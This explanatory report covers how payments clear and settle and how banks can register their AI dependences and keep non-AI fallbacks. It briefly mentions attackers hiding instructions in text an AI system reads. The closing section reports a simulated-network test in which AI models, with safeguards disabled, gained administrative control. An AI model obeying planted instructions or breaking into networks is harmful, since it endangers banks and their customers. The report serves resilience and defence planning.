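# Designing payment systems that people can run and audit without AI

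## How payments work and where AI has entered

A payment system is the set of accounts, messages, computers and rules that moves money from one bank account to another. Banks and other payment firms run it together with a central bank, which holds the accounts that banks use to pay each other. Deterministic software has long done most of the routine work. It follows fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input, so a programmer can check it line by line. More recently, the same firms have added artificial intelligence (AI), which learns its behaviour from data. AI now scores payments for fraud, answers customers and helps to write the payment software itself. A firm that relies on AI needs a way to carry on if the AI fails, someone switches it off, or the supplier withdraws it. Carrying on without AI is usually much easier than carrying on without computers.

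### One bank transfer

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *How do card payments work?* divides an electronic payment into instruction, authorisation, clearing and settlement. Clearing is the exchange of information about who owes what. Settlement is the final transfer of money between banks that discharges what one owes the other. Two more stages matter to anyone who checks the books. Posting is writing the payment into the customer's account, and reconciliation is comparing two independent records of the same payments and explaining every difference.

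Suppose a tenant in Lyon sends €900 of rent to a landlord in Munich as an instant transfer. She types in the landlord's name and account number. Before she can approve the payment, her bank must tell her whether the name matches the account number. The European Central Bank's *Instant Payments Regulation* page lists the possible results as "match", "close match", "no match" and "other". Once she approves, her bank's software checks that she has the money, reserves €900 in her account and sends a message to TIPS, the instant payment platform of the euro area's central banks.

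The European Central Bank's *TIPS technical description* covers the remaining steps. TIPS validates the message and reserves €900 in the French bank's TIPS account. It forwards the payment to the German bank, which accepts it. TIPS then moves the money between the two banks' accounts and confirms the transfer to both, and the German bank credits the landlord. If the German bank had refused, TIPS would have released the reserved money, according to the Bundesbank's *Useful information* page.

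Four account records have now changed: the tenant's, the landlord's, and one in TIPS for each bank. Each bank keeps its own customer's record, while the central banks keep the two in TIPS. That separation is what makes reconciliation worth doing. For either bank, over any period:

closing TIPS balance = opening balance + payments received − payments sent + money moved in from its other central bank accounts − money moved out to them

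If the bank's own list of payments does not produce the balance that TIPS shows, someone has to find the payment that explains the gap. The arithmetic doesn't require AI, and a small bank could do it in a spreadsheet on a quiet day.

### One card purchase

Shoppers see only the first second or two of a card purchase, but it takes far longer to complete and involves parties they don't see. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), written after a meeting with Mastercard officials, sets out the steps for the United States. Some of its figures are old, so it is most useful for the order of events.

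A shopper buys $40 of groceries with a credit card. The shop's terminal sends the card details through the shop's bank (the acquirer) and the card network to the bank that issued the card (the issuer). Software along the way checks that the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and at least $40 of credit is available. It also applies fraud controls. The issuer puts a hold on the $40, and the approval goes back to the terminal. Mastercard gave its network's average response time as 130 milliseconds. No money has moved yet, and the shop's system and the issuer each have only a record of the approval.

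The shop sends its approved sales to the acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day, and the acquirer passes them to the network. The network sorts them by issuer, sends each issuer a file of its own cardholders' purchases, and calculates a net figure for each bank. An issuer whose cardholders spent $5 million and returned goods worth $200,000 would owe $4.8 million, before fees. The banks want to check the file before they release funds, most of which then travel over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire transfer service. Afterwards the issuer matches each item in the file against its own record of the approval, drops the hold and posts the purchase to the shopper's account. Most shops have their money within 24 hours. If the goods never arrive, the shopper can dispute the charge, and if the dispute succeeds, the money goes back through the same settlement process.

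Deciding whether to approve a card purchase takes a fraction of a second, and the bookkeeping that follows takes hours. People could slowly do much of the bookkeeping, but they couldn't approve purchases fast enough to keep a supermarket queue moving.

### RTGS, batch and instant systems

Tompkins and Olivares (2016), in *Clearing and Settlement Systems from Around the World*, studied 27 countries that had modernised their payments. These countries generally had a system for large payments, a batch system for retail payments and, in most cases, a newer real-time retail system.

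Large payments go through a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, which settles payments between banks one by one and in full. A central bank usually runs the system, and the euro area's is called T2. Cash managers at the banks watch balances during the day and decide which payments should go first when funds are short.

A batch system collects payments such as wages and bills over several hours, sorts them, and works out what each bank owes. The card network's overnight file is also a batch. The delay before settlement helps human operators greatly, because a clerk who spots a mistake in a payroll file at noon may still be able to withdraw it before the banks settle.

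An instant payment system gives the payee the money in real time or close to it, as close to 24 hours a day as possible. *Developments in retail fast payments and implications for RTGS systems*, a 2021 report by the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, uses roughly this definition and counted more than 60 jurisdictions with such services. The banks may settle with each other after the customer has received the money. In the United Kingdom and India, the payee's bank advances the money until settlement, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *How do fast payment systems work?*, whereas TIPS settles each payment as it arrives.

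TIPS also depends on T2 for its money. TIPS runs day and night, but banks can move funds into it from T2 only while T2 is open. A bank that runs short on a Sunday cannot top up from T2, and TIPS, which has no queue, immediately rejects any payment the bank cannot cover. *T2 (TARGET2) / TIPS*, from the Dutch payments association Betaalvereniging Nederland, therefore says banks must set aside enough money for the hours when T2 is closed. A person still decides how much to set aside, but has to do so before the weekend.

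### Why nobody can decide within an instant payment

In the European Union, the Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 (available on EUR-Lex) requires the payee's bank to make the money available within 10 seconds after the payer's bank receives the order. If no confirmation arrives in that time, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account to its earlier state. The industry's own rulebook allows nine seconds for the whole process, according to the European Payments Council's *SEPA Instant Credit Transfer* page.

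The countdown also starts earlier than it used to. Under the older arrangement, which the Bundesbank describes, the payer's bank time-stamped the payment only after finishing its checks and blocking the money. Since October 2025, the bank's checks have counted toward the nine seconds.

The speed of instant payments has already pushed people out of one step in the payment process, sanctions screening. Banks used to compare the names on each transfer with lists of people whose assets governments have frozen. The software flagged a very large number of payments, nearly all of them wrongly, and staff cleared the false alarms by hand. They had no time to do that for an instant payment, so the banks rejected whatever the software flagged. Engineers say that such a check fails closed, meaning that the payment stops when the check cannot give an answer, whereas a check that fails open lets the payment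 through. EU lawmakers responded by taking the check out of the payment. Banks now compare their own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and again as soon as a new measure takes effect. People still do the review work, but at a time of day when they are able to do it. Banks' duties on money laundering and other kinds of sanctions remain.

One clause in the regulation leaves room for manual operation, in which people decide on, enter or release payments themselves, using ordinary software or paper. When a customer hands in an instant payment order on paper, the 10 seconds begin only once the bank has entered the order into its system. The bank must do that as soon as possible, but the law sets no limit in seconds. A clerk can therefore read the order, query it and type it in before the software processes the payment.

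Ten seconds is too short for a person to check a payment, but the software that does it doesn't have to be AI. Checks against a balance, a spending limit and a list of blocked accounts are all deterministic and run in milliseconds.

### Where AI acts now

The widest recent survey of AI in finance is *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), which included 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions). The percentages below are shares of the firms that answered each question. Where the survey had no category for a task, this section uses the nearest one.

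| Where AI acts | What it does there | Fully deployed | Pilot or development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Estimates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent | 29% | 28% |
| Money-laundering and sanctions alerts | Flags suspicious customers and payments, helps investigators (survey category: money laundering and customer identity) | 24% | 28% |
| Payment repair | Suggests corrections to payments that have got stuck | no figure | no figure |
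| Cash management | Forecasts and plans a bank's balances (survey category: all treasury work) | 6% | 17% |
| Customer service | Answers queries and takes requests | 27% | 46% |
| Software writing | Drafts, tests and reviews code | 42% | 33% |
| Incident handling | Spots attacks and faults, helps find the cause (survey category: cybersecurity) | 19% | 29% |

These numbers probably understate how much payment traffic passes through an AI system. The sample includes firms that hardly handle payments, and it counts a tiny fintech as much as a giant bank. Size matters a lot here. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a UK survey it ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The top ten respondents accounted for 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From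 The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

Fraud scoring is the use of AI that matters most to a payment in progress, because the score has to arrive before the money leaves. The Financial Stability Board, in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), found that banks and payment firms of various sizes widely use machine learning to examine payments in real time. One large bank in its case studies also uses an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) to look for new fraud patterns and propose rules to catch them. Human analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though the agent can't account for all of that drop. If the bank switched the agent off, the approved rules could keep working, but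 they would gradually become outdated.

The use of AI in payment repair is harder to count. A payment gets stuck when, for instance, an account number is wrong or a field is empty, and someone then has to find out what the sender meant. At a panel that the US payments association Nacha wrote up in *How AI is Integrated into Modernized Payment Models* (2026), a payments executive from a software vendor described AI that gathers the background to such cases and recommends a correction. Vendors have an interest in describing their products favorably. Another speaker, a consultant, would not yet let a model decide by itself to move money.

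General-purpose AI is still experimental in cash management. A Bank for International Settlements working paper, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), tested ChatGPT as a bank's cash manager in a simulated RTGS system. Without special training, ChatGPT kept a reserve for emergencies and sent urgent payments first. The result is impressive, but the payment scenarios were made up and no bank's money was at stake.

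AI for customer service, by contrast, is in production at about a quarter of the firms in the Cambridge survey and on trial at nearly half. Software writing is the most mature use. Code that an AI system wrote keeps running after the firm switches the AI off, so the firm may still be able to run its payments but struggle to fix the software. It may also struggle to handle incidents, since the Financial Stability Board lists finding the root cause of faults among the jobs that coding assistants now do.

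Few firms have let AI make payment decisions. Of the UK respondents who completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and even counting planned systems, fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as initiating payments. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that only 105 firms completed the full survey and that they do not represent the whole sector.

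### Three different losses

"Operating without AI" can mean at least three things, and a plan for one of them may be useless for the others.

In the mildest failure, the AI is off but the ordinary software still runs. The ledgers are intact, messages go through, and TIPS and the card networks work as usual, so money can still move. The firm loses its fraud scores, alert rankings, suggested repairs, chatbot and coding assistant. It has to choose between letting more fraud through, stopping more honest payments and finding more staff. Extra staff cannot check instant payments one by one, so fixed rules have to screen them.

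The main payment system, whether the RTGS system, the card network or the instant platform, can also fail while the bank's own computers still work. The bank's AI may still work too, but it will be of little help because the bank has nowhere to send the payments. The bank needs another route, such as a later batch or a simpler emergency facility for the most urgent payments.

In the worst case, all the computers are down and staff cannot see or change balances. They have to work with cash, paper and any lists printed beforehand, then enter everything later without paying anyone twice.

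A bank cut off by its AI supplier still has working computers, so a plan to switch to paper forms would give them up for no reason. The opposite mistake, counting on backup computers to cover the loss of AI, is easier to miss. A second data centre protects against a fire in the first, but if both send their fraud checks to the same outside model, both lose those checks when the model becomes unavailable. The two kinds of loss can also overlap. Faulty AI-written code could bring down a payment system, and engineers who have come to rely on AI for diagnosis would take longer to restore it.

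Designers have to decide which of these losses people must be able to keep a payment service running through, and for how long. UK firms have part of the answer from their regulator, the FCA, which expects them to stress-test their AI systems and keep fallback options, as The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes. A fallback is a prepared way to keep a service going, usually slower or smaller, when its normal means fail. How long it must last varies greatly with the loss. If a central bank's RTGS system crashes, paper only has to last until the bank restores the system. An AI supplier may never return, so the firm needs a fallback it could use permanently.

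## Listing what would stop if the AI stopped

A bank can't prepare a fallback for AI it doesn't know it depends on. Lewis Silkin reports that 86% of the 196 firms responding to the newest Bank of England and FCA survey used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The Legal 500 warns that the mix of firms and the questions have changed since 2024, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Knowing that a bank uses AI is little help in working out which of its services would stop without it. For that, the bank needs a register that lists, for each service, the AI it relies on.

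UK firms already have most of what they need to make this list, because the operational resilience rules require them to name their important services, map what each one depends on, and set an impact tolerance, which is the longest or largest disruption the firm has decided it can bear. AI belongs on that map like any other technology. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a University of Oxford paper, that it is often missing because of how firms organise themselves. Model-risk teams and AI committees check whether a model is accurate and fair, while resilience teams check whether a service would survive the loss of one of its parts. The two groups rarely share a register, so a fraud model can pass every accuracy review without anyone having planned for its loss.

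### Where the dependences hide

The simplest way to build the register is to follow a payment through the service. An outgoing instant transfer goes through the name check, the balance check, the fraud check, the message to TIPS, the posting and the reconciliation. At each stage, someone records which software is used, who supplies it, whether it uses a model, and what happens if the model doesn't respond. The last answer may surprise the managers. For example, the fraud check may fail open, meaning that the payment software waits half a second for a fraud score and then lets the payment through without one.

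Much of a bank's AI comes in products it buys. Third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems in the UK survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin. Firms also know less about these systems. For AI built in-house, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for third-party AI. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract, according to The Legal 500.

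The bank therefore has to question its suppliers, including those that don't sell AI itself. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to include service providers that depend on AI tools. The bank should ask which model the product uses, who hosts it, how much notice the supplier gives before changing it, and what the product can still do with the model switched off. If a supplier can't answer the last question, it has probably never tested the product without the model.

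Some AI has no contract behind it. In a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 92% reported at least one large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) developed or running outside formal governance, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft sell AI and tools for managing it, so they stand to gain from an alarming figure, but a bank can easily check its own systems by searching its network records for traffic to the main model suppliers.

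Dependence on AI that comes from staff cuts is harder to spot because it doesn't show up in any list of software. Suppose ten people used to investigate stuck payments and three do so now, with an AI system suggesting the corrections. The software inventory lists the system but doesn't show that work once done by seven people now depends on it. Old business cases are a good place to look for these cuts, because the paperwork for a project that promised to save seven salaries describes which manual work the bank gave up.

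The tools that engineers use to repair the system also belong in the register, even though no payment passes through them. A bank can review its last ten serious incidents and note what the engineers opened first. If they pasted the error logs into an AI assistant each time, the recovery time in the bank's plans depends on the assistant being available. The worst arrangement is one where the assistant runs on the outside service whose failure the engineers are trying to diagnose.

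### Criticality and substitutability

Once the bank has its list, it needs to decide which entries deserve attention. Shelby offers a five-step method: map the AI behind each service, classify each use, extend impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as outages, make sure the fallbacks would work, and review each supplier across all services.

The classification rests on two judgements. Criticality is how much the AI contributes to an important service, and so how badly its failure would hurt that service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without that particular AI, and it has three classes:

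- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or supplier within acceptable effort and time.
- **Degradable:** the service could fall back to a reduced or non-AI path, such as manual operation or a deterministic rules engine, within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** no workable fallback exists, and losing the AI means losing the service.

Combining these classes with high or low criticality produces four tiers.

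| Tier | Criticality | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Seek assurance from the supplier, plan for exit and continuity, tell the board, and redesign the service so that the use leaves this tier |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set an impact tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain and monitor it, and watch for it spreading into critical services |
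| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring and change control |

The first two tiers differ only in whether the fallback works. Shelby's central claim is that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Firms routinely name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but it protects them only if the people are on staff, can still do the job without the AI, and practise often enough to keep the skill. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate, the AI is irreducible "whatever the register claims".

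That standard is demanding and seems right, because a procedure for checking payments by hand is of little use if the people it names left two years ago. The standard also adds columns to the register for who would run the fallback and when they last ran it, which an ordinary software inventory lacks.

### Failing without stopping

Shelby's third step exists because AI can fail while still running. Banks usually monitor whether a system is up and how quickly it responds. An AI system can pass both checks while its answers become less accurate, a problem called silent degradation. It happens when the model isn't updated to reflect changes in the world, or when a supplier changes the model behind the service.

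A hypothetical bank handles a million payments a month, of which 500 are fraudulent. In January its model stops 400 of them. By June criminals have changed their methods, and the model stops 250. It still answers every request in 50 milliseconds, so the uptime chart shows no problem. Leaving aside false alarms, the share of payments it handles correctly falls only from 99.99% to 99.975%, although the number of frauds it misses rises from 100 to 250. The bank may not find out until customers report the thefts.

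To catch this earlier, the bank has to measure how accurate the model's answers are. Shelby suggests watching for changes in the incoming data, testing the model on cases with known answers, and deciding beforehand how much error to accept. Rerunning the same thousand old payments every morning would reveal that a supplier had changed the model overnight, but not that a new kind of fraud had appeared, because the old payments contain no examples of it. To find new fraud, people need to examine a sample of recent payments, including ones the model approved.

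Few banks seem to watch closely for model drift. Only 19% of those in the SAS and Microsoft survey monitored it in real time, IT-Online reports, though the survey dealt more with credit and risk decisions than with payments. Fixed rules also become outdated, but a programmer can find the rule that let a bad payment through.

Some AI systems, especially large language models, can give different answers to the same input. An engineer who wants to know why an assistant recommended releasing a payment may run the case again and see it recommend the opposite. This also makes testing less reliable, because one correct answer doesn't guarantee the next. Many conventional fraud models return the same score every time, so the register should record whether the outputs of the bank's system can vary.

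The register should include notes on two more of Shelby's failure modes, which an uptime monitor would miss. An attacker can hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, which is especially dangerous if the system can act on them. A system with authority to act can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

### Many banks, one supplier

A bank with a sensible plan for each use of AI may still be in trouble if several uses depend on the same model. Shelby's last step is therefore to add up everything that depends on each supplier. A model that supports a chatbot, some office tools and the checking of new customers' documents may not be critical to any one of them, but losing it would disrupt all three at once.

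The same thing happens across the industry. Lewis Silkin reports that in the UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models over an online interface accounted for 54%. Firms described many of the cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested plans for leaving. The percentages are shares of relationships, so they don't show how much payment traffic would stop if one supplier failed. No single bank could work that out, because it can't see what other banks have bought.

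A supplier can disrupt the banks that rely on it even when its systems haven't failed. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt several firms at once. A supplier can also change a model that many banks use. Members of the AI Consortium that the Bank of England set up in 2025 discussed how little control firms have over such changes, which often come at short notice, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). They also noted that systems built on different models can fail together because they share other dependencies.

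UK authorities have begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle were designated "critical third parties" on 10 July 2026. techUK thinks the regime might later extend to the developers of the most advanced models. Supervision may make a supplier more reliable, but a bank still needs a plan for when the supplier is down.

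### A register for one bank

Consider an invented mid-sized bank with six AI uses.

| AI use | What remains without it | Criticality | Class | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scores for instant payments | The old rules engine, which staff still update | High | Degradable | 2 |
| Customer chatbot | A contact centre able to take the full load | High | Degradable | 2 |
| Cash forecasts | Two cash managers with a spreadsheet | High | Degradable | 2 |
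| Coding and fault-finding assistant | A second assistant on another supplier's model | High | Substitutable | 2 |
| Search for networks of mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money | Nothing, since there is too much data for people to search | Low | Irreducible | 3 |
| Suggested repairs for stuck payments | Eight clerks who can repair them by hand | Low | Degradable | 4 |

At first, the bank has nothing in Tier 1. Then the technology department proposes closing the old rules engine because it costs money to maintain, the AI catches more fraud, and nobody has needed the engine for three years. The bank agrees, and fraud scoring moves to Tier 1 that day, because without the AI's scores the bank would now have to let instant payments through unchecked or stop them altogether. The model is as accurate as it was the day before, so a review of it would show no change. Shelby gives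 a very similar example, in which a firm replaces its rules for monitoring transactions, and suggests maintaining a set of fallback rules.

A bank can come to depend on its chatbot more slowly. The chatbot handles most enquiries, so the contact centre looks overstaffed, and the bank stops replacing people who leave. After two years the centre has fewer than half its former staff. At some point in those two years it lost the ability to handle all enquiries without the chatbot, but nobody decided that this should happen, and the register still lists the chatbot as "degradable". The entry needs to include a minimum number of trained staff, so that a manager who wants to go below that number has to change the tier first.

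The mule-account search could become critical without any cuts. At first it gives investigators leads to follow when they have time. If the fraud team later lets it block accounts automatically, it becomes part of a critical service but still has no fallback.

Suppose the chatbot, the repair tool and the main coding assistant all run on the same outside model. The bank knew this about the chatbot, but the repair tool's vendor mentioned it only when asked. If the model goes down, the contact centre needs extra people on the same morning that the clerks have to take over every repair again. If both fallback plans rely on the same twenty branch employees, either plan would work alone, but the bank couldn't carry out both at once. The register should therefore list who would staff each fallback, by name or team, so that any double booking is easy to see.

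### Weaknesses of the tiers

Shelby illustrates the framework with three stylised examples and reports no trial at a real firm. There is no evidence yet that banks using the framework recover faster or find more hidden dependencies than banks using an ordinary inventory. Shelby describes the classification as qualitative and suggests that later work could score the effort and time needed to replace each AI.

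Until someone does that, two sensible people could place the same use in different tiers. The repair tool above, for example, is low in criticality on most days, because a delayed correction is a nuisance. But if the stuck payment is the money for a house purchase, the buyer would surely disagree. Shelby's table of tiers also has no row for a use that is low in criticality and degradable. Tier 4 is the natural place for the repair tool, since working clerks are at least as good a protection as a second supplier, but that is an interpretation.

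A bigger difficulty for a bank that wants to operate without AI is that Tier 2 accepts another AI as a substitute. The coding assistant in the example has a backup from a different supplier, which is enough if one supplier has an outage, but not if a regulator restricts both models or the bank stops using such tools. The register needs a separate column stating whether a non-AI path exists.

A use's class also depends on how much time there is to replace the AI. A bank might be able to change its fraud-scoring supplier in nine months, which makes the use substitutable if the current supplier is slowly going out of business. If the supplier has an outage tonight, the same use is irreducible unless the bank has rules to fall back on. Recording one class for an outage tonight and another for a permanent loss would account for this difference, but would require one more column.

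The third step, monitoring for wrong answers, is also much easier with a model the bank hosts than with one it reaches through a supplier's interface. Shelby acknowledges this, and the UK figures on outside systems suggest the difficulty affects a large share of the most important uses. The framework is a reasonable way to sort a list and start a discussion of each entry, but its tiers shouldn't reassure anyone until the bank has switched the AI off and watched what happened.

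### Cash management as a future dependence

The best time to enter an AI use in the register is before anyone relies on it, because keeping a fallback is easier than rebuilding one. The use of AI in cash management is roughly at that stage. The Bank for International Settlements experiment with ChatGPT gives some idea of what banks might hand over to AI.

Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, gave the model written scenarios of the kind a cash manager faces in an RTGS system. Each scenario described the bank's available money, its queued payments, and the chances of an urgent request and of incoming funds. The model had to send, delay or partly carry out the payments, and recommend how much money to set aside at the start of the day. They then varied the probabilities, amounts and wording to see whether the model's answers held up.

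The model typically delayed small, non-urgent payments to keep its reserve for urgent ones. If a bank has €10 million, a €1 million payment in its queue, and some chance of an urgent €10 million request, sending the small payment first would leave it unable to make the large one. The model still delayed small payments when the chance of an urgent request was very low.

Whether such caution is wise depends on the costs. Holding the small payment makes sense if

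chance of the urgent payment × cost of failing to make it > cost of delaying the small one

If a failure would cost €20,000 and a delay costs €20, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1%. If the delay costs €2,000, the chance has to be above 10%. A bank would want to know that the model changes its answer at about the right probability for the bank's own costs.

When the model predicted that money would arrive later in the day, it recommended setting aside a modest amount at the start. In another test, it worked through a questionnaire of cash-management tasks and referred suspicious instructions to a person. As the scenarios grew more complicated, its choices stayed sensible but varied somewhat between runs. Aldasoro and Desai compare this variation to human managers' discretion. The comparison is fair, but people can ask a human manager the next day to explain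 her thinking.

The experiment looked at one bank at a time and tested an assistant that proposes actions for people to carry out or override. The abstract also became more modest between versions. The working paper asked whether an AI agent could "perform" this kind of management, while *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, as published in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, asks whether AI models can "assist with" it.

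Testing one bank misses the most worrying possibility, which is that several banks using the same cautious model may all wait for each other to pay. Suppose bank A owes €10 million to B, B owes the same to C, and C owes the same to A. If any of them pays, the money can travel round the circle and settle all three debts, but if they all wait, nobody gets paid. Aldasoro and Desai call for simulations with several agents before any system-wide use. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund has raised a similar concern about payment agents that act in unison because they rely on similar models.

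A bank piloting a cash-management agent can call it degradable for now, because its cash managers still do the work. Deterministic software could also handle part of what the model did, for example by holding non-urgent payments whenever the balance would fall below a set amount. Choosing that amount and knowing when to ignore the rule both take experience. The cash managers should write down how they make these two decisions during the pilot, while they still make them every day.

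## Deciding the minimum service and counting the people it needs

A register of AI uses shows a bank what could stop, but not how much of its work must continue. No bank can prepare to do everything by hand, and most payments can wait. A late payroll file can leave people unable to pay their rent, while a transfer between a customer's own savings accounts could wait until next week with little harm. The bank has to decide in advance which payments to protect and how late each can be, and work out how many people that takes, because during an outage every customer will think their own payment is urgent.

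### Choosing the order

A payment's urgency is better judged by what happens if it is late and how many other payments depend on it than by its size. The average payment in T2, the euro area's RTGS system, was €4.5 million in 2025, but half of all payments were below €6,770, according to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. A single transfer that settles a retail batch may include thousands of people's wages. A bank that is late paying a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers of securities, could be put in default even though it has the money.

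An invented bank might rank its payments like this:

| Order | Payments | Latest acceptable time | If they are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cash that clearing houses call for | The hour the clearing house sets | The bank may default |
| 2 | Transfers that settle retail batches | The batch system's cut-off | Thousands of wages and bills wait |
| 3 | Files of wages and pensions | The morning of pay day | Households run short |
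| 4 | House purchases, and payments for customers in hardship | The same day | A sale collapses, or someone can't buy food |
| 5 | Everything else | The next working day or later | Mostly inconvenience |

A clerk should be able to apply the ranking using only what is written on the payment, without phoning a manager. CPMI-IOSCO's *Cyber resilience toolkit* (2026), voluntary guidance from the international standard-setters for payment systems and securities markets, advises operators to define which transactions are critical and tell participants the rules in advance. The list of critical transactions also has to be short. In T2's main settlement service, 6.8% of payments had "urgent" priority in 2025. That would be roughly 29,000 payments on an average day, too many for the emergency facilities that central banks use when the main system is down.

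Sending payments early protects them too. In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions took some online services down after a cyber attack. Its minister, Pat McFadden, said it cleared payments several days in advance, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*. Regular pensions and benefits continued. One student reported a missing payment, but the department saw no sign that the attack had caused any delays. It put extra staff on the phones and asked people to call only about urgent problems, such as hardship or a missing payment, according to its notice *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*. New claims could wait because the department could backdate them where appropriate. A bank can gain time in the same way by asking employers for their payroll files two days early.

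### What the rules require

The best-known time limit comes from the international principles that CPMI-IOSCO published in 2012 and expanded on in 2016. Under these principles, operators of payment systems and other market infrastructure should be able to resume critical operations within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. According to the National Law Review, the two-hour limit applies even in extreme scenarios, but operators should weigh the need to settle against the danger of spreading a cyber attack by restarting too soon.

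The 2026 toolkit also asks operators to plan for missing the two-hour target. If attackers have corrupted the records, a quick restart would process more payments using wrong balances. The operator may do better to settle the critical payments by an alternative route that day and reopen the main system the next morning. The emergency service must therefore be able to run at least until the close of business.

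Banks in the UK choose an impact tolerance for each important business service, so there is no single time limit. They must show that they can stay within each tolerance under "severe but plausible" disruption. Shelby notes that the transition period ended in 2025, so this requirement is now in force. Banks should base the tolerance on the harm a delay would cause, because a bank that bases it on how quickly its IT department thinks it can recover is sure to pass its own test.

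The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms, including banks, insurers and payment institutions, since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risk, plan for continuity, test their resilience, report incidents and control the risks from suppliers. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so these duties cover it. But neither DORA nor the UK regime requires a specific number of staff, and a bank could try to meet both with a second AI supplier, so a bank that wants people to be able to run the service has to add that requirement itself.

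### Tolerances for wrong answers

A tolerance in hours works for a system that stops. For one that keeps running and makes mistakes, the bank needs to limit the damage, and the limit then determines how quickly it has to notice:

time to find and stop the fault = wrong payments the bank can bear ÷ wrong payments per hour

Suppose an AI tool corrects 50 stuck payments an hour, and the bank decides it can tolerate 20 payments going to the wrong account. If a faulty update makes 2% of the corrections wrong, the tool misdirects one payment an hour, and the bank has 20 working hours to catch the fault. If 20% are wrong, the bank has two hours. The same bank might manage without the tool for two days, since its clerks can make the corrections, so in this case wrong corrections are much more urgent than an outage.

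Shelby wants firms to set the point at which a declining model counts as failed, and to switch to the fallback when the model reaches it. For fraud, a small random sample of payments can miss the decline. The hypothetical model described earlier missed 100 frauds in a million payments in January and 250 in June. If staff reviewed 2,000 approved payments at random each month, they would usually find no fraud in either month. If missed fraud were 50 times as common among first payments to a new payee as among payments overall, a sample of 2,000 of those first payments would contain about 10 frauds in January and 25 in June. At three minutes a payment, the review would take 100 staff-hours a month.

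The bank could then switch to fixed rules whenever the sample contains more than 20 frauds. Under a Poisson distribution, a month like January would trigger the switch by chance about 0.2% of the time, and a month like June would trigger it about 80% of the time. The reviewers would have to recognise the frauds in the sample, but some fraud is discovered only when a customer complains.

### Choosing the scenarios

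An AI supplier's outage is the obvious scenario to plan for, and probably the easiest. The supplier might also withdraw permanently, or the bank might discover that a model has been wrong for a month. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman add an easily forgotten case, in which the AI still works but the bank's own risk staff suspend it because they no longer trust its output.

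The worst plausible case is an attack that disables both payment systems and the tools meant to defend them. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that the most advanced AI models could already do more in cyber security than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They introduced no new requirements, but suggested that firms consider AI-enabled defences to keep up with AI-driven attacks. A bank that adopts these defences has another AI dependence to record in its register, and may lose them during an attack.

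The UK AI Security Institute's results from December 2026 make such an attack look more plausible. The institute built a simulated company network without planting a way in, and told OpenAI models to gain administrative control of its research section. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Automated protection was running on the machines throughout. An attacker with administrative control of a group of computers can often switch off their protective software, although the test didn't require the models to do that.

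The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also gives some reason for doubt, because neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the challenges in the hardest category, although GPT-6 Astra was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware.

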